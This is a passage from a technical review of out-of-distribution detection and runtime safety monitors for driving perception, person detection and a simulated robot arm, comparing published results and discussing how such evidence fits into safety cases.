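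On RoadObstacle, PROWL outperformed Maskomaly, the only trained competitor in the table. The team's own run of Maskomaly gave an average precision of just 0.96%. This single comparison is weak support for the paper's claim that PROWL outperforms trained methods on this dataset.

To move PROWL to a new setting, engineers only need to replace the list of classes and the examples. For railways, the team listed six classes, including rails, platforms and people. No public test images existed, so they used an image generator to insert strange objects into real railway scenes. The score was intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. PROWL alone scored 8.0% because it flagged trees and buildings, which were not on the list. With CutLER it scored 83.3%. The maritime test was easier because everything except sea and sky counted as an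 obstacle. PROWL scored 62.4% alone and 73.3% with CutLER. Both results are promising, but the railway score comes from artificial objects and may not hold for real ones.

The list of classes is also a weak point. In one railway image, PROWL reported an ordinary car as unknown because cars were not on the list. Faulty examples can cause the opposite error. In the street scenes, the outlines for "road" included part of the test vehicle with its Mercedes logo, so PROWL labelled those areas as road. It also tended to fail in dark images.

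PROWL therefore tests for something different from OODformer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish the conditions a system was designed for from the part of those conditions that its model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the intended conditions, while a rare European sign is inside them but the model may not have learned it. PROWL compares a scene with the engineers' list, so it can find unlisted objects, but it does not check whether the car's own network can recognise the listed ones. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) also point out in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that an unfamiliar object does not always cause an error.

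### Road-anomaly benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have much higher average precision than PROWL. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports 96.4% on RoadAnomaly for PixOOD and 94.1% for its own method, with false-alarm rates of about 4%. The best scores it reports on the secret test images of the larger benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, are 96.6% for anomalies and 95.3% for obstacles.

Later work has improved on PROWL's scores using the same general approach. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) also combines a pretrained vision model, DINOv3, with object outlines from a second model, and reports a new best result on the obstacle test. Unlike PROWL, SAFe trains small additional models on street scenes to estimate how probable each embedding is for each known class. It also prompts the outlining model to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and removes them from the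 result. This addresses the kind of background that PROWL alone flagged in the railway images, although engineers would have to choose new terms for settings other than roads.

Results vary more among methods that need no training. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists two such methods with average precisions of 85.6% and 50.0% on RoadAnomaly, so PROWL's 75.3% would fall between them. The dataset has only 60 images, so a few difficult ones could change the ranking. Another method, *DynProto* (2026), extends the use of prototypes to unknowns. During operation, it collects suspicious images, groups them, and averages each group into a prototype.

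High benchmark scores can still overstate how well a method would work in a car. The standard scoring for one of these tests counts only the road surface. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) reports an average precision of 87.5% under this rule, but it also reports many false alarms beside the road, and a real system must process that area too.

Mu and colleagues criticise existing methods for relying mainly on unusual appearance. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. They therefore trained their model on more than 6,000 images in which ordinary background objects appear on the road. PROWL would probably miss such hazards too, because a fallen traffic sign still resembles the prototype for traffic signs.

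### Prototypes that people can understand

A prototype can also serve as an explanation if a person can see what it stands for. In the 2022 prototype study, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann, Maureen Monnet and Roscher tested two existing networks designed for this purpose. ProtoPNet learns typical image parts for each class and classifies a new image by its similarity to them. ProtoTree arranges such parts in a decision tree. Fifteen people looked at the parts that the networks had learned for ten everyday classes. They guessed the class correctly in 98% of cases for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, but found only 27% and 20% of the individual prototypes fully useful. Some prototypes showed only background, and others matched the wrong thing, such as a prototype of a snowmobile's skis that also matched wheels and whole vehicles.

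The group later adapted ProtoPNet to grade spinal fractures in CT scans. In *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes*, Sinhamahapatra, Shit and colleagues (2024) added a training penalty for prototypes of the same class that are too similar to each other. Without it, the network tended to learn the same image part several times, because there were few fractures to learn from. Average accuracy over the three classes (healthy, moderate and severe) rose from 64.8% with ProtoPNet to 76.3%. The new model correctly graded 13 of the 18 moderate fractures in the test set, compared with 4 for ProtoPNet, but only 9 of the 14 severe ones, compared with 12.

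Two radiologists then judged the three closest prototypes for each fractured vertebra. They considered the prototypes relevant to the grade in 100% and 84% of cases, but saw a visual similarity between the matching areas in only 59% and 65%. These results are better than the earlier user study suggested, but the questions were different, and two raters and 32 fractures are a small sample. One prototype for healthy vertebrae also revealed a flaw in the model. It showed the windpipe, which lies near the chest vertebrae. Few chest vertebrae in the data had fractures, so the model had learned to treat a nearby windpipe as a sign of health.

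## Catching failures during operation

A runtime monitor is meant to keep wrong predictions from causing harm, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for unfamiliar inputs, which are often not the ones the network gets wrong. Even a perfect OOD detector would raise a needless alarm if the network correctly recognised a dog in a photograph much brighter than any in its training data. It would also raise no alarm if the network missed a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene because a parked car hid the person's legs.

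### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches. They also point out that the border between familiar and unfamiliar is vague. When they brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught.

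They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each test image. In 18 tests with unknown classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were distorted pictures of known classes or pictures manipulated to deceive the network.

Such tests probably understate the problem because they contain many unknown images. Suppose a network classifies 94% of familiar images correctly and is tested on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unknown images. It makes 60 errors on the familiar images and 1,000 on the unknown ones. A perfect OOD detector flags only the unknown images, so it misses 60 of the 1,060 errors, or 6%. With only 10 unknown images, it would miss 60 of 70 errors, or 86%.

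Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from several research fields by the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. No method beat plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. One of the methods was the Mahalanobis distance in a pretrained vision transformer, which is very similar to OODformer's score. The results on CIFAR-100 show where it helps (lower is better):

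| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |

The distance score was better only for the unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax look worse than it is. Computers usually store softmax scores with 32 bits, which rounds many high scores to exactly 1, so a monitor can no longer rank them. This happened to 82% of the transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. With 64 bits, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions rose from 85.9% to 94.9%.

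The objection applies more to some of Roscher's studies than to others. The remaining error rate from 2020 also counts confident errors on familiar images, but the AUROC scores for OODformer and the clustering study measure only how well a detector separates known from unknown images. Two later studies he co-authored come closer to measuring what matters for safety.

### Checking people against their body parts

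Franziska Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, built a monitor that looks for contradictions instead of unfamiliar images. One detector draws boxes around whole people, and another draws boxes around eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and lower legs. The monitor then makes two checks:

1. For each body part, it looks for a person box that covers enough of the part. If there is none, it reports a missed person at that place.
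2. For each person box, it looks for at least one body part with enough overlap. If there is none, it reports the person as a probable false detection.

Suppose a parked car hides everything but a person's head and one arm. The person detector finds nothing, but the part detector draws a box of 400 pixels around the head. If the monitor requires an overlap of half the part's area, a person box would have to cover at least 200 of those pixels. No box does, so the monitor raises an alarm. The rule can fail in a crowd. If a nearby person's box covers 300 of the 400 pixels, the monitor assigns the head to that person and raises no alarm.

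The team trained the detectors on 13,483 images from DensePose, a dataset with hand-labelled body parts. They tested the monitor on 11,691 images from MS-COCO, the larger dataset on which DensePose is based, and on 2,971 from Pascal VOC, which was not used in training. They compared three systems, each with three detector designs. The baseline checks the person detector against a second person detector, another system checks it against a separate body-part detector, and the third uses a single network trained to detect both people and body parts.

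The results for one design, Cascade R-CNN, on MS-COCO show how much the body parts help:

| Source of the check | Images with a missed person | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person detector | 3,903 | 132 | 20 |
| Separate part detector | 3,903 | 1,651 | 440 |
| Joint network | 3,975 | 2,069 | 475 |

A second person detector adds little because it tends to miss the same people as the first. The separate part detector raised an alarm for 42% of the images with a missed person, and the joint network for 52%. The part detector's advantage over a second person detector depends on the design. With YOLOX, it gave about twice as many correct alarms, rather than twelve times as many.

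The paper's abstract reports a reduction in missed people "by factors of up to 9", but this figure compares the net scores of the separate part detector and the second person detector. Each score is the number of missed people that the monitor caught minus the number of "ghost" body parts, which belong to no real person. The part detector's score was up to nine times higher on MS-COCO and up to five times higher on Pascal VOC.

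The number of people who remain undetected falls by much less. Suppose the first detector misses 1,000 people. If the second person detector catches 60 of them and adds 10 ghosts, its balance is 50. If the part detector catches 500 and adds 50 ghosts, its balance is 450, which is nine times as high, but the number of people who remain undetected is less than half lower, at 500 instead of 940.

The other headline figure, up to 50% fewer false detections, comes from joint training, not from the monitor. The number of images with at least one falsely detected person fell by 25% to 50%, depending on the detector design and dataset. With YOLOX on Pascal VOC, for example, it fell from 192 to 96. Schwaiger and colleagues do not know whether the body parts themselves caused the drop or whether training on any additional classes would have helped. The monitor was of little use as a check for false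 detections because, with the joint network, it rejected about as many real people as false ones.

The check requires images with labelled body parts, which are expensive to produce, and using a separate part detector means running a second network. About one alarm in five in the table was false. The team chose the overlap thresholds that gave the best results, so thresholds fixed in advance might do somewhat worse. The tests focused on people whose boxes cover at least 2,247 pixels (about 47 by 47), so they provide little evidence about distant pedestrians.

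### Learning to predict missed people

More recently, Zimmermann and colleagues, from two other Fraunhofer institutes, trained a monitor directly on a detector's failures. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on tens of thousands of MS-COCO images and labelled each image "unsafe" if the detector had missed anyone. Their monitor converts the detector's internal features and an embedding from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, into two vectors of 64 numbers each. It learns to make these vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone, and it rejects an image when the angle between them is large.

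With no monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images. The team set the monitor's threshold so that it would wrongly reject 5% of safe images, and in the images it accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people. Three standard OOD methods reached only 65.1% to 65.5%, and their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 52.5% to 54.3%, close to chance. This supports the objection by Guérin and colleagues, since almost all of these failures occurred on familiar kinds of image. But the comparison favours the new monitor, because it learned from labelled failures and the OOD methods did not. A simpler monitor that used only DINO and was trained with the same labels reached 69.1%.

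The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad weather, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for new visual domains, but its results contradict this. On sketches, an OOD method beat the new monitor by 34.1% to 29.5%, so OOD detection may still be useful when the scene really is new. The monitor also has to run DINO on every image, which adds considerable computation.

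Monitors can also use video to notice missed objects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-guided landing, calls OOD detection "at best, a rough proxy" for a model's errors. One alternative it describes is a monitor that flags objects that suddenly disappear or change their label. Such a monitor can catch a detector losing sight of a pedestrian, but only if the detector had already found the pedestrian.

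### Stopping a robot arm in time

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Once trained, it produces an action for any input, even one unlike those it was trained on. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) examined whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors would warn of such inputs early enough to prevent accidents.

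They trained an agent to control a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. Under normal conditions it succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the scene in five ways that the agent had not experienced, and ran 100 attempts with each. They counted an accident when the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. There were no accidents in the normal scene and 198 in the 500 attempts with changed scenes. Some attempts with the heavy box succeeded despite an accident, so the success rate alone would have understated the danger.

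The three detectors correspond to different ideas of what makes a situation unfamiliar:

- The nearest-neighbour detector compares the current positions and movements of arm and box with those recorded in training.
- The sequence detector uses a network with a memory to predict the next several steps, and measures how far the prediction is from what happens.
- PEDM, which Haider, Roscher and two colleagues had introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. It can therefore notice that an object does not respond as expected.

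All three did well on the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90 for telling changed scenes from normal ones. But AUROC doesn't measure how early a warning comes, and it counts an alarm as correct even if the agent is coping with the change.

The team therefore worked out how early an alarm would have to come if the fallback was to stop the arm. They replayed each accident from the same starting conditions, stopping the arm one step before the accident, then two, and so on until the accident no longer happened. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps ahead, depending on the scene. An alarm counted as successful only if it came by the last step at which stopping would still have prevented the accident.

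By this stricter measure, the nearest-neighbour detector gave a timely alarm for 52% of accidents, the sequence detector for 55% and PEDM for 65%, averaged over the five scenes. They also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of attempts without an accident. The published rates for PEDM correspond to the following numbers:

| Change to the scene | Accidents | Preventable by stopping | PEDM alarm in time | Alarms in attempts without an accident |
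|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |
| Total | 198 | 151 | 122 | 227 of 302 |

PEDM gave a timely alarm for about four in five of the accidents that stopping could have prevented. Its poor result for the moving box is mostly due to the fallback, since even a perfect detector could have prevented only 27 of those 68 accidents. For the heavy box, the detector was the main problem, because the box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it, which leaves little time. The nearest-neighbour detector, which does not model how objects respond, caught only 3 of the 30 heavy-box accidents in time, but it did best with the box near the edge, where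 the position is unusual.

These numbers come from replays in which the detectors did not control the arm, so they are estimates of how many accidents the detectors could prevent, not measurements of an actual reduction. A major drawback is that the arm would also stop in three-quarters of the attempts that had no accident.

Needless stops could occur in normal scenes too. The team set the thresholds so that 99% of normal data counted as familiar, so 1% of normal steps trigger an alarm. If those alarms were independent, about 40% of normal attempts lasting 50 steps would have at least one. In practice alarms tend to cluster, so the share would probably be lower. A system could wait for several alarms in a row before stopping, but that would leave it less time to stop.

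Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific", because it cannot distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) note in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that earlier studies had not agreed on how to define "unfamiliar" for deep RL agents.

### From a detector to a safety case

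A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A good detection score is only one piece of that evidence. Haider and colleagues propose that engineers first define the system's operating conditions and consider what kinds of unknown event could occur, then choose a detector suited to those events, a threshold and a fallback. The safety case has to justify each choice. The order matters because, in the heavy box example, a team that had considered only unusual positions might have chosen the nearest-neighbour detector.

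In a 2025 review of OOD detection in safety cases, Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "familiar" as "safe". A detector that is right 99% of the time can still leave serious hazards. They agree that a system may handle an unfamiliar situation safely, but the safety case no longer guarantees this because it assumed other conditions. An alarm can therefore be justified even if no error follows. This is a reasonable defence of OOD detection against the objection by Guérin and colleagues, although it does not help with errors on familiar inputs.

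The review also distinguishes between responses to unfamiliar inputs. A system may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from a new kind of road sign, for example. Some alarms require a human operator or a fallback with reduced performance. A lasting change, such as a new road layout, may require engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case. The review concludes that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are not sufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, citing the 2020 study by Adrian Schwaiger, Roscher and two colleagues.

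The same questions arise in the industrial work of Roscher's department on quality inspection and people recognition. An inspection line can usually hold a doubtful part until someone checks it, so a false alarm mainly creates extra work. A robot working near people has to stop before it touches anyone, and if its perception system misses a person, there may be no alarm at all. The robot's safety case would need not only an AUROC score but also evidence of how often the system misses people and how early it warns.
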